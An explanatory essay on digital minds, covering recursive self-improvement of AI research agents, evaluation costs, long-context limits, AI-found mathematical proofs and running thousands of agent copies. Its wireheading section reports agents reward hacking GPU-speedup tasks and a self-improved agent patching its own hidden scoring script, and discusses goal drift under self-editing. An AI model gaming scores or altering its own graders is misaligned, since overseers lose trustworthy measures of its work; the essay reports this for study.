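Yudkowsky expected human programmers to do nearly all the useful work at first, because a weak AI would be bad at understanding any complex system, including itself. He also thought the speed of strong self-improvement could not be inferred from the growth of human culture, since culture began with an intelligence that was already powerful.

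### An agent that rewrote its own scaffold

One of the clearest working examples is AIDE², a system from the startup Weco AI. It improves a research agent, which takes some existing code and a measurable goal, such as the accuracy of a prediction, and edits the code to get a better score. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, describe a loop that treats the research agent's own code in the same way:

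1. A supervising agent reads the earlier versions of the research agent and their grades, then proposes a rewrite of the best one so far.
2. The rewritten version attempts a set of tasks: training machine-learning models, solving puzzle-like optimisation problems, and improving the scaffolds of other agents. Each task has a fixed budget, so the new version can't win just by spending more.
3. As it works, the version sees only a public score. It hands in one solution per task, and a program scores that solution on hidden data.
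4. The average hidden score is the version's grade. If this is the best grade so far, the next round starts from the new version. Otherwise the old one stays in place.

The weights never change. The supervising agent used Claude Opus 4.7, and the research agents used Gemini 3 Flash, a cheaper model.

In an eight-day run without human help, the system proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's production agent, which its engineers had developed over two years, scored 0.749 on the same tasks. In two more runs, the system accepted two and four rewrites.

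The most interesting change was to how the agent searches. The original always built on its highest-scoring solution, so nearly everything it tried descended from one early draft. The final version switches between five general strategies, including cautious edits and aggressive rewrites. It favours strategies that have scored well but keeps trying the others. Every five steps, it also takes the best solution so far and continues from it with a different strategy. Like boredom in people, this helps stop the agent from refining one idea forever, and a mind that switched off its boredom entirely would probably need a similar rule.

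Another change saved money. The original agent included its whole history in every request to the model. The final version includes a short summary instead, which made a typical request between 7 and about 50 times shorter, depending on the benchmark. With shorter requests, a fixed budget can cover more attempts.

An agent selected on one set of tasks might be good at only those tasks, so Srikanth and colleagues compared the agents on four benchmarks that were not used in the run. Higher scores are better.

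| Benchmark | Original agent | Final agent | Weco's human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (optimisation problems from programming contests) | 1536 | 1790 | 1511 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning competitions) | 0.678 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench (machine-learning research code) | 15.0% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

The final agent beat the original on all four. It clearly beat the human-built agent on ALE-Bench, but its leads on MLE-Bench and FML-Bench are small enough to be due to chance. The weather result is striking because none of the selection tasks involved physics, but it comes from one task that each agent attempted three times.

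The system is less recursive than it sounds because Weco's human-built agent, which supervised all 99 rewrites, stayed the same throughout. In Yudkowsky's terms, this is weak self-improvement.

Srikanth and colleagues also tried the strong kind. They put the version from round 47 in charge of the loop and compared it with the human-built supervisor, starting both from the same research agent and running each three times for 50 rounds. The self-improved supervisor's final grade averaged 0.780, and the human-built one's averaged 0.782. The self-improved supervisor got close to its final grade after about 20 rounds, compared with about 40 for the human-built one, but the results varied too much to tell from three runs whether it was faster, and more runs would have cost too much.

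### Changing how a model learns

Training algorithms seem a more promising target than scaffolds for self-improvement that keeps building on itself. A better scaffold helps one agent make better use of a model, while a better training algorithm would improve every model trained with it, including the models inside future agents.

*AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can design such algorithms. It used ten research projects, eight with a training algorithm to improve and two with a method for combining or trimming finished models. An agent had four hours with one powerful graphics chip to improve the method, and could check its ideas against a quick, approximate score. The researchers then ran its code from scratch for up to twelve hours and scored the resulting model with a test the agent had not been able to run.

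Chi and colleagues scored the results from all ten projects on one scale, where a useless model scores 0, the project's existing algorithm scores 0.1, and a perfect result scores 1.0. The mean score across 290 attempts by six AI systems was 0.166. The best system, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250. In 124 attempts, the agent produced something worse than the existing algorithm, or nothing usable.

The scale makes the agents look worse than they are, because a perfect score can require solving every problem on a hard programming test or predicting every word of a text with certainty. No training algorithm could make such predictions. The study also didn't compare the agents with human researchers, and 0.25 might be a good score for an expert after an afternoon's work.

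Chi and colleagues had a language model sort the submissions by what the agents had changed, and it could classify 263 of them. In 141, the agent had adjusted only settings such as the length of training or the learning rate, without changing how the model learns. The other 122 changed the training goal, the feedback, the update rule or the data. Their average score was 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the 141. Stronger systems made these deeper changes more often, so the gap does not prove that the changes caused the higher scores.

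When the systems reasoned at the longest setting instead of the shortest, 64% of submissions changed how the model learns, up from 8%, and the mean score rose from 0.094 to 0.196. So the agents' weakness comes partly from not attempting this harder kind of change.

Some of the successes were impressive, though a good researcher might have done the same. To find the best way to average 72 image-recognition models, one agent built a tool that evaluated a combination in 0.38 seconds instead of about 190, then used it to compare five methods. In another project, agents switched from trial-and-error learning to imitating optimal moves and got a perfect score.

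### The ceiling set by the weights

An agent that rewrites only its scaffold may eventually run out of useful changes. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) compares such an agent to a craftsman who can do more with better tools, but whose hands never become more skilful through changes to his workshop.

Suppose we score the quality of an agent's work, and let *B* be the highest score it could reach with its current weights and any scaffold it could build. If it starts at a score of *V*, its later gains can't total more than *B* − *V*, so if it keeps improving forever, the gains must shrink towards zero. To exceed *B*, the agent has to change the model's weights or design.

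The argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that quality has a maximum for given weights, which is plausible for a test with a top mark of 100% but less obvious for open-ended work such as mathematics, where there is always another theorem to prove. The second is that a new scaffold can make new results possible without changing the weights. For example, an agent might write a script that lets it test each part of a program separately, then fix faults it could not previously check. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose an experiment that would add such abilities to a fixed model one at a time, but they have not run it.

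Even if the argument is right, it doesn't establish how high the ceiling is. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) raised a small open model's score on a benchmark of programming exercises from 50.8% to 93.3% just by having the agent rewrite its scaffold, so the model had started far below its ceiling. Human culture suggests the same, since writing, laboratories and computers have greatly extended what people can do with much the same brains.

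A good scaffold can also make up for a weaker model. On ALE-Bench, Gemini 3 Flash with AIDE²'s final scaffold scored 1858, while the much stronger Claude Fable 5 with the original scaffold scored 1796 on the same budget. But on MLE-Bench, the final scaffold didn't clearly improve Fable 5's results, perhaps because they were already close to the best any scaffold could get from the model there.

Some systems change their weights while in use. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that adjust a model on the inputs it is handling, for instance by training it to give consistent answers to slightly altered versions of the same input. Thinking for longer, by contrast, usually leaves no lasting change in the model. Such learning during use could raise the limit on what a system can do, although much of the research so far aims to keep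 a model accurate when its inputs change.

### The cost of judging one's own edits

A self-modifying agent has to determine whether a new version of itself is better or only did well by chance, which takes much more compute than writing the new version.

Suppose an agent succeeds on 50% of tasks, and an edit raises this to 52%. The agent tests each version on its own random sample of tasks. It wants an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real (80% power), and at most a 5% chance of seeing a difference where there is none. The number of tasks each version needs is

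*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.52 × 0.48) / (0.52 − 0.50)² ≈ 9,800.

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% and 80% requirements. The difference between the two success rates is squared in the denominator, so confirming a small improvement takes a very large number of tasks. If the edit had raised the success rate to 60%, fewer than 400 tasks per version would have been enough.

*Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026) describes a system in which writing a change cost about $0.12 and testing the new version on 50 programming tasks cost $6. At that rate, testing on 9,800 tasks would cost nearly $1,200. Testing on only 50 is affordable, but one extra success changes the score by two percentage points, so the result provides almost no evidence about a small improvement.

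A paired test, in which both versions attempt the same tasks, needs fewer tasks because neither version can look better by getting easier ones. Only tasks that one version solves and the other fails affect the comparison. If these make up 10% of the tasks, the test needs about 1,950 tasks. The reduction is smaller when an agent's results vary between attempts, because the two versions will then get different results on some tasks even if the edit does nothing. Fu and colleagues use a fixed set of tasks because they found that an earlier system, which used random samples, gave high scores to versions that had drawn easy tasks.

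Testing many edits also makes false positives more likely. If an agent tried 99 useless edits and applied the 5% standard to each, two or three would look like real improvements by chance. A final check on fresh tasks, like the four extra benchmarks for AIDE², helps catch such mistakes.

Agents can also judge an edit by reading it. Fu and colleagues had a language model compare the code of two versions and pick the better one, at about four cents per comparison. They used these judgements to decide which versions to develop further and which to test first.

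Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) left out the task tests altogether in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*. Their agent writes several separate changes to the same version of itself, reads them all, and combines the ones that fit together. A simple program checks only that the result runs properly. The agent's success rate on 60 software tasks rose from 60.0% to 85.6%. Of two methods that test new versions on tasks, one reached 86.7% but took about nine times as long, and the other reached 88.3% but took about three times as long. With only 60 tasks, the differences between the three methods' success rates could easily be chance.

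This shortcut depends on the agent being able to read its own scaffold, so it would not work for changes to the weights.

Even with shortcuts, self-modification pays off only when the agent has many similar problems to solve. In one of Fu and colleagues' experiments, a search costing about $150 raised the success rate from 14.2% to 35.1%. If each attempt costs $0.12, the cost per solved task falls from about $0.85 to $0.34, and the search pays for itself after roughly 300 solved tasks. An agent with a single hard problem would usually do better to spend the money on solving it.

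### Wireheading and drifting goals

A mind that can edit itself might make itself feel successful without achieving anything, which is called wireheading. Sotala gives the example of an upload that is distressed that its friends may die and edits itself to believe they will always be alive. Afterwards it may see no reason to undo the change.

One reply is that a mind that wants its friends to live would refuse the edit, because it can foresee that the edit would not keep them alive. This seems right for a mind that cares about the world and thinks clearly about consequences. It is less reassuring about a mind that cares mainly about a feeling or a score, or one that makes the edit in a moment of despair.

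AI agents already do something similar, called reward hacking, when they raise a score without doing what the score is meant to measure. Srikanth and colleagues tested for it by asking agents to speed up small programs that run on graphics chips. An agent counted as reward hacking if its program looked faster in an isolated test but then crashed, or lost more than half the speedup, when training a real model. The original agent reward hacked in 55% of cases and the final one in 32%, although the loop had never selected against reward hacking. The rate for the human-built agent was 39%.

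The hidden scores may have helped, because a version could not raise its grade simply by exploiting the public score. But the agent's code could still change how its own work was graded. One hidden scoring script crashed whenever a single test failed, and the final version of the agent included a patch that fixed it. The patch was sensible, but another rewrite could have used the same access to cheat.

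AI4AI-Bench keeps its scoring program out of the agent's reach and runs it only after the agent has stopped work. This is a good defence as long as someone else controls the test, but a mind with complete control over itself would have to set and protect its own tests.

Goals can also drift even if no single edit looks wrong. Suppose each edit has a 99% chance of leaving a mind's goals intact, independently of the others. After 100 edits, the chance that the goals are still intact is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

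Sotala describes two remedies. A mind could prove mathematically that an edit preserves its goals, or it could test the edit on a copy first. A proof would give much stronger assurance than a test. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, makes only changes it can prove beneficial. But such proofs are generally impractical, as Srikanth and colleagues note, so working systems rely on tests. Tests show only how a modified mind behaves in the situations someone thought to include.

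### How modifiable are minds?

Sotala's condition that minds be easy to modify may not hold. He cites Richard Loosemore's argument that a whole mind's behaviour may not follow in any simple way from the rules its parts obey. Even then, a mind could improve itself by trying many related designs and keeping the ones that worked, though progress would be slower.

Today's self-improving agents work much like this. AIDE² proposes changes for a reason, but it keeps them because they score well. The final agent is hard to interpret, and the researchers don't know which parts matter. For example, one rule penalises solutions whose high scores might be luck, but when the researchers replayed it over past runs, it had never changed the agent's choice. An agent can improve without becoming easier to understand, and leftover rules like this one could make later changes harder to predict.

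The answer to Sotala's question depends on which part of itself the AI changes. An agent can edit its scaffold directly, but its weights are easy to change only by training, because one weight can affect many different abilities.

### Why an upload would be harder to edit

An upload would consist of a program that simulates neurons and a huge file describing one person's neurons. Engineers could rewrite the program to run faster, and the upload would have the same thoughts sooner. To change how it thinks, someone would have to change the simulated neurons or their connections.

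The upload could still learn as people do if the simulation reproduced learning. But AI developers have a procedure for adjusting all of a model's weights towards a chosen result, and nobody has one for a brain. The upload's scaffold would be its notes, software and working habits. Improving these would help, but people can already improve their own.

Brains are also a bad starting point for a redesign, because evolution could not change many parts at once. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the genetic code, which uses 64 three-letter "words" to specify only 20 amino acids and a stop signal, so many words are redundant. Evolution still can't give a redundant word a new meaning, because the word already appears throughout the organism's genes and the change would affect all of those genes at once. Brain systems probably depend on one another in a similar way. Dopamine, for example, is important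 for motivation, movement and learning, so an edit intended to remove procrastination could have unwanted effects.

Sotala suggests starting with changes that doctors already know how to make, by simulating the effects of drugs or surgery. An upload could target the change precisely and restore a backup if something went wrong, which a surgical patient cannot do. It could also try the change on a copy first, though the copy would presumably be a person too. Some side effects, such as a slow loss of interest in other people, might take months of the upload's experience to appear.

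Motives require the most care to modify. An upload that removed its boredom might also lose the restlessness that made it a good scientist. If it changed enough of what it cared about, its friends might reasonably doubt that it was still the same person.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

If strong self-improvement were under way, AI companies should be progressing faster as their AI gets better. AI does a great deal of their work. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Claude had written more than 80% of the code added to the company's production software as of May 2026.

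By Amdahl's law, though, AI could write most of the code without speeding up research much. If coding takes up 30% of a research project's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole project goes only about 1.4 times as fast. Researchers still have to choose what to try, wait for training runs and interpret the results.

In an interview published on 29 November 2026, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term broadly, for AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug successor systems. This is a much weaker claim than saying that AI improves itself without people.

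AI could make a major contribution to AI research without speeding it up. Srikanth and colleagues point to a long-standing trend in which research needs more and more spending for the same progress. If AI research is following this trend, AI's contribution may only be keeping progress steady. To find out whether this is happening, Google DeepMind would have to estimate how fast it would have progressed without AI, and a remark in an interview is not enough to establish that. AI that assists scientists in this way would fit a stage Yudkowsky described in 2002, in which AI has taken over a significant part of the work but overall progress still depends on human creativity.

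## Instant access to information

A digital mind might know far more than a person without modifying itself. Early writers expected it to recall any stored fact instantly, and language models can already answer questions on almost any subject people have written about. But anyone with a phone can look up a fact in seconds, so speed alone is a small advantage.

A search engine helps only people who know what to ask. A doctor who doesn't suspect a link between a food and a disease will not search for one. If she knew the research on both, the relevant fact might come to mind while she was thinking about a patient, and she could immediately combine it with everything else she was considering. A mind that had read everything could in principle do this across all fields.

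### What people can hold, read and remember

People can keep only about four separate items in mind at once, unless they can rehearse them or group them into familiar chunks. Experts can fit more into each chunk, as a chess master does with a group of pieces, but only in their own field. Someone combining facts from several unfamiliar fields soon has to write them down.

Adults read English non-fiction at about 240 words a minute. At that rate, someone who read eight hours a day for 50 years would read about 2.1 billion words. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, one of the models in the injection experiments, on about 15 trillion tokens, roughly 5,000 times as much text.

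People also forget most of what they read. In the 1880s the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised lists of nonsense syllables and measured how much time he saved when he learned them again. He saved 44% of the original time after an hour and 21% after a month. People remember meaningful material longer, especially if they review it regularly, but nobody has time to review everything they have read in several fields.

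### Fish oil and Raynaud's disease

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, showed that published papers could together imply a promising medical idea that no one had noticed. In Raynaud's disease, cold or stress narrows the small blood vessels in the fingers and toes, which turn white and hurt. Papers on the disease reported that patients' blood was often unusually thick and that their platelets tended to clump. Other papers reported that fish oil thinned blood and made platelets less likely to clump. The two groups of papers did not cite each other, and Swanson found no earlier publication suggesting fish oil as a treatment.

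Swanson reasoned that if A changes B, and B matters in disease C, then A might help with C. Such an argument gives a reason to run a trial, and *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) describes one. Researchers randomly gave 32 patients either fish oil or olive oil, and neither the patients nor the researchers knew who was taking which. Fish oil delayed attacks in the cold for patients who had Raynaud's on its own, but not for those whose Raynaud's came from another disease. The trial was small, but it suggests that Swanson had found a real connection.

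One person could not check every pair of research topics for such links. Ten thousand topics form about 50 million pairs. Someone who spent a minute on each, eight hours a day, would need about 285 years, and nearly all the pairs would yield nothing. Swanson's method reduces the work by considering only pairs that share a middle term, such as thick blood, but someone still has to know both literatures well enough to notice that term.

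### Where an AI keeps information

A language model can draw on its weights, its context window, or an outside source that it searches with a tool.

Of these, only the weights can supply a fact from the training data without the model having to look for it. However, a model that doesn't know an answer may produce a plausible one just as fluently. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Claude Fable 5 ranked first on a test of factual recall but only 15th on a measure of how well models avoid giving false answers when they don't know. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later model, Mythos 5.1, reports that the model declined to answer less often than its predecessor and gave more right answers but also more wrong ones, so its overall score hardly changed.

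False recall does more damage when an idea combines several facts. If each recalled fact independently has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all five facts behind an idea are right is only 77%. Knowledge stored in weights also goes out of date. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, and its training data ended in June.

Searching an outside source can fix both problems, but a model that is confident in a wrong answer has no reason to search. Even a model that checks every fact has the doctor's problem, because it can't search for a link until something suggests that one exists.

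Models can also store notes in files and read them later, though some benefit more than others. When Anthropic had its models play the card game *Slay the Spire*, file-based memory improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as it improved that of an earlier model, Opus 4.8.

### How well models use long inputs

A model can access the text in its context window word for word. A window of a million tokens holds roughly 750,000 words, which would take a person about 52 hours to read. But the size of the window is a poor guide to how well a model uses the text in it. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) compared three models in March on a test that hides eight items in a very long text. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% at a million tokens and Gemini 3 Pro scored 24.5%. GPT-5.4 scored 36.6% on texts of about half a million to a million tokens.

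Newer models are nearly perfect on simpler retrieval tests, but finding a stated fact is the easiest thing to do with a long text. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested two harder abilities. One is keeping track of a situation as it changes. In one task, each of 100 tables has three balls hidden under five cups. The text lists a series of cup swaps, and the model must then say where the balls on one table ended up. No single sentence contains the answer, but a patient person could work it out with pen and paper.

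Leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google often did no better than a simple guess on this task and two similar ones when the inputs were 512,000 tokens long. Some smaller models wrote out every swap in their chain of thought until they ran out of tokens. The researchers had told the models not to solve these tasks with code. An agent could probably solve them easily by writing a short program, so the results show a weakness of models more than of agents.

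The other ability is learning a pattern from many examples, such as predicting a chess player's next move from hundreds of past games. Some models improved as the input grew, but most eventually got worse, even though more examples should make the task easier. One model, given a long record of market data, inferred from two examples that the answer was the last number listed. It applied that rule and ignored the rest of the record. This weakness matters for discovery, which often depends on weighing a lot of evidence together.

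*Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) found that leading models did well on many basic tasks with long inputs, but their scores dropped sharply as the tasks became harder. In *General Decision Models* (2026), all three models tested made the least use of evidence near the middle of the text. People similarly remember the beginning and end of a list best.

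These figures go out of date quickly. One benchmark tests how well a model can follow links through a network described in a million tokens. Opus 4.8, one of the models Yen and colleagues tested, scored 68.1 on it and Fable 5 scored 79.4, according to jc-aiwiki, a wiki that collects benchmark scores.

A scaffold can also avoid long inputs by regularly replacing the context with a summary, much as AIDE²'s final agent summarised its history to save money. *You don't need long context* (2026) found that leading models lost little or no accuracy this way on a broad range of long tasks. People do much the same when they take notes. But a summary may leave out a detail whose importance nobody has recognised yet, and Swanson's discovery depended on such details.

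### Why had models discovered so little?

In February 2025, Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question* quoted the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who was puzzled that language models had memorised nearly everything people had written, yet had not made a single new connection that led to a discovery. Patel thought that even a moderately intelligent person who knew so much would notice that two things cause the same symptom and see a possible cure. This is close to Swanson's reasoning. The economist Tyler Cowen, who writes the blog, recalled joking in 2023 that models had made such connections and "we just haven't asked them", but by 2025 he was less sure.

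The writer Gwern Branwen suggested two explanations in *LLM Daydreaming*. A model's weights stay frozen after training, so it can't learn from its own work, like a person with amnesia. It also thinks only when given a task, whereas people's minds wander, and they can have an idea long after they have stopped working on a problem.

He proposed a program that would imitate this wandering. It would repeatedly pick two stored facts at random and ask a model to look for a connection. A second model would judge the result, and the program would add the good ideas to the store, where they could combine with others. Since almost every pair would be useless, he guessed that this might make AI up to 20 times as expensive to use.

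### The unit distance problem

A much clearer answer to Patel came from mathematics. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat sheet can be exactly one unit apart. A row of evenly spaced points gives *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*.

Erdős found that a grid has more pairs of points at some longer distances than at the distance between neighbours. Since 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7², each point in the middle of a large grid has 16 others at a distance of √65. A grid of *n* points therefore has about 8*n* such pairs, and shrinking it by a factor of √65 makes that distance one. Some larger numbers are the sum of two squares in even more ways, but they need a larger grid. The best result from this method is about *n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*) pairs, where *C* is a constant. The exponent falls towards 1 as *n* grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement of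 points could keep the exponent above 1 by a fixed amount.

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal general-purpose model had disproved the conjecture. The company had tested the model on a collection of Erdős problems. For infinitely many values of *n*, the model found arrangements with at least *n*^(1 + *δ*) pairs, where *δ* is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that *δ* can be 0.014. At that rate, each doubling of the number of points raises the number of pairs per point by about 1%. The true maximum is still unknown, and the best proven upper limit is proportional to *n*^(4/3).

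The tools came from algebraic number theory, which studies number systems that extend the ordinary whole numbers. Erdős's grid is one of these systems, the Gaussian integers, if the point (*a*, *b*) stands for the complex number *a* + *bi*, where *i*² = −1. Some ordinary primes split into factors there, such as 5 = (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*). Numbers such as 65 are the sum of two squares in several ways because their prime factors split like this.

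Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, checked the proof and simplified it. The nine mathematicians' version works roughly as follows:

1. Choose a richer number system in which each number has *f* complex coordinates instead of one. Its whole numbers, suitably scaled, form a regular lattice in a space of many dimensions. Keep the lattice points that lie within a fixed range in every coordinate.
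2. Choose the system so that some ordinary prime splits into many factors. Combining these factors in different ways produces a huge supply of numbers whose size is exactly 1 in every coordinate. Adding one of them to a lattice point gives another lattice point exactly one unit away in each coordinate.
3. Keep just one coordinate of each point. This is a complex number, so it marks a point on a flat sheet, and the pairs are still one unit apart.

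This gives at most *a*^*f* points and at least *b*^*f*/2 pairs, where *a* and *b* are fixed and *b* is larger than *a*. The number of pairs is then at least half of *n*^(log *b* / log *a*). That exponent is above 1 and stays the same as *f* increases.

The hard part is finding number systems with more and more coordinates in which *a* and *b* do not get worse. The lattice must not become too sparse, and the chosen prime must keep splitting. Number theorists already knew how to build such sequences, called infinite class field towers, using a theorem that Golod and Shafarevich proved in the 1960s. One worked example in the simplified proof has an exponent only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸ above 1, which is enough to disprove the conjecture.

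The model extended Erdős's idea by taking pieces of a fixed size from different number systems. Sawin explains why experts could easily miss this. The natural way to extend the idea is to choose one richer number system and take larger and larger pieces of it. That just gives Erdős's old result again, so the choice of system seems to make no difference.

### Breadth, patience and new ideas

Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, says that for a human to make the discovery, a good mathematician would have had to spend a lot of time on the problem, seriously try to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed, think other number systems worth exploring, and know enough class field theory to finish the proof. Broad knowledge mainly helps with the last of these. The others depend more on time and on willingness to pursue an unpromising idea.

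The experience of number theorist Jacob Tsimerman supports this. He had briefly tried to build a counterexample from number systems with a limited number of coordinates. He thought of letting the number grow, but found this "a very scary dynamic" that often fails and takes a lot of time to explore. He had much of the relevant knowledge and part of the idea. He suggests that AI may have the advantage of being able to explore such difficult approaches for longer without getting overwhelmed.

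Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the experts who studied the proof could have found a counterexample themselves in a similar time. But before the model's proof, nobody had a reason to bring them together to look for one. Daniel Litt, another of the nine, suspects that mathematics has missed some good results because of specialisation. On this view, a single mind with wide knowledge helps because nobody has to work out which experts to call.

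The mathematicians disagree somewhat about how original the proof is. Arul Shankar thinks it shows that AI can have "original ingenious ideas". He says the model's chain of thought ran quickly through a vast range of ideas, mostly for counterexamples, and became methodical once it reached the crucial one. Bloom calls the construction a natural but far from trivial extension of Erdős's, and notes that it introduces no powerful new geometric tools.

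To make the question more precise, Timothy Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the length of the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. If the hints take *k* bits to write down and the expert then needs time *t*, the difficulty is roughly 2^*k* + *t*, because someone without the hints might have to try every possible set. The hints for this proof might include "look for a counterexample" and a suggestion to try number systems with more and more coordinates. Gowers guesses that the full set would be fairly short, and that a related theorem proved by Larry Guth and Nets Katz would have needed a longer one.

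Gowers's measure helps explain what broad knowledge contributes. A mind that already knows the relevant literature needs few hints about where to look, and a patient one can try many possibilities. But each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities, so patience is not enough when a proof needs several surprising ideas. Gowers stresses that he is speculating, and he expects AI to soon solve problems that are harder to explain this way.

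Wood also points out that the model's paper did not cite closely related earlier work. Readers would normally assume that a human author had not known about that work, but a model may well have learned from work it doesn't cite. A model has no reliable record of where it learned the facts it recalls from its weights.

### What the disproof answers

A model has now connected two distant fields and made an important discovery even though its weights were frozen, which answers the main part of Patel's question. According to Alon and colleagues, the model produced the mathematics in one go, and people then used another AI tool to improve the presentation.

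Notes can also partly make up for frozen weights. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a later run on the same problem by agents using Gemini 3.1 Pro without internet access. The scaffold passed partial results, objections and failed attempts from one round to the next, and over 15 rounds the agents independently reached the same central idea. This was a less demanding test than the original because the researchers already knew a counterexample existed.

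People had already been giving AI systems Erdős problems for months, though, so simply asking was not enough. The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed* reports that about 50 were solved in early 2026, by people, AI or both, and that several of the solutions were short or no harder than a challenging homework exercise. The earlier models had presumably read much of the same number theory, so better reasoning probably explains much of the newer model's success.

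The model also found the connection while working on a problem someone had given it, whereas Patel's well-read person would notice it while thinking about something else. Developers can partly make up for this by having many agents work through long lists of problems, but those lists contain only questions someone has already thought to ask.

Mathematical results are also unusually easy to check, because experts can confirm a surprising connection by reading the proof. The link between fish oil and Raynaud's disease needed a trial with patients, and an AI that proposed thousands of such medical links would still have to wait for trials to test them.

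### What an upload would gain

An upload could have a fast connection to stored data, but its own memory would remain human. It would still have to think to look up a fact and then read it, and it could hold only about four unfamiliar items in mind at once.

An uploaded mind that ran a thousand times as fast as a brain could read 750,000 words in about three minutes of ordinary time. It would still experience this as 52 hours of reading, and it would forget much of the text, as any reader does. It could also keep a searchable recording of everything it had seen, which would help when it knew what to search for.

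A fact would come to the upload's mind unprompted only if the upload had learned it in the usual way or someone had edited it into the simulated brain, which nobody knows how to do.

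## Copying an AI: ten thousand agents on one problem

Copying a digital mind creates new minds that then develop separately. Of the capabilities the early writers listed, this one follows most directly from being software, because nobody has to understand how a mind works to duplicate it. In September 2026, OpenAI had about 10,000 agents, all running the same model, work on one of the most famous problems in mathematics, and they solved it in under four days.

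### What a copy costs

Every mathematician has to learn calculus separately. Sotala points out that a child needs two or three decades to become productive, and raising one to age 18 in the United States cost more than $200,000. A digital mind needs training only once, and each further copy costs only the hardware to run it.

Suppose training a model costs $1 billion. If agents using the model work for a thousand hours in total, training adds $1 million to the cost of each hour. If they work for a billion hours, it adds $1. People can't spread the cost of an education this thinly, because each person has only one working life.

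Many language-model agents can share one copy of the model's weights. Running the model doesn't change the weights, so the same chips can use them for many agents at once, each with its own context window. All the agents share what the model learned in training, but if one proves a useful result an hour into the work, it has to send that result to the others, as a person would.

In 2012 Sotala estimated that a digital mind could run about 12,000 copies of itself if it broke into as many computers as the best hackers of the day and personal computers became a hundred times as powerful. OpenAI has now run nearly that many agents without hacking any computers.

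### The Navier–Stokes run

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air, water and blood move. For a fluid that can't be compressed, with its density set to 1, the main equation is

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u*·∇)*u* = −∇*p* + *ν*∇²*u* + *f*

Here *u* is the velocity at each point, *p* is the pressure, *ν* is the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and *f* is any outside force, such as a push from a propeller. The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid and the right side is the force on it, so the equation is Newton's second law.

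Mathematicians wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which they call a blowup. Viscosity works against this by smoothing out the motion. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for either a proof that blowups never happen or an example of one. The example could include an outside force, as long as it was smooth.

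Rearranging the equation shows why such an example is hard to find:

*f* = ∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u*·∇)*u* + ∇*p* − *ν*∇²*u*

Anyone can write down a motion that blows up and use this formula to calculate the force it needs. But the terms on the right grow without limit as the blowup approaches, so the force usually does too. In a valid example, these terms must cancel precisely enough to keep the force smooth. OpenAI's agents found one, a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches out like spaghetti, spinning faster and faster while its energy stays finite.

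The agents built on an unusual strategy that the Spanish mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains. The two combined an infinite sequence of well-behaved solutions, or "layers", into one that blows up. The combined force was not smooth enough for the prize problem, and the AI systems overcame this last obstacle.

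According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company began the work on 1 September, after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two of the Clay Institute's problems. It divided its agents into groups and set them to work on all the open prize problems and some easier ones. Agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group. For the Navier–Stokes problem, OpenAI asked some groups to prove that blowup never happens and others to give an example of it.

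One of the easier problems concerned the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents worked on it for about 50 hours and found a blowup that needed no outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them the Euler solution. It encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used Codex, its coding agent, to pass the most useful ideas from each group to others. The winning group, which had about 10,000 agents running at once, had received this kind of help. Partway through, OpenAI switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model when it became available, an upgrade no employer could give a human staff.

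The agents finished the proof 88 hours after the first of them started. GPT-6 Astra, a less capable OpenAI model, then spent 17 hours translating it into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. After a Lean check, people only need to confirm that the theorem stated in Lean is the one they meant to prove.

Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* describes a dispute over credit. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster put drafts into Codex while working on closely related equations with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. He has asked whether OpenAI's model benefited from those drafts. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's unpublished work, but it can't rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products improved its models.

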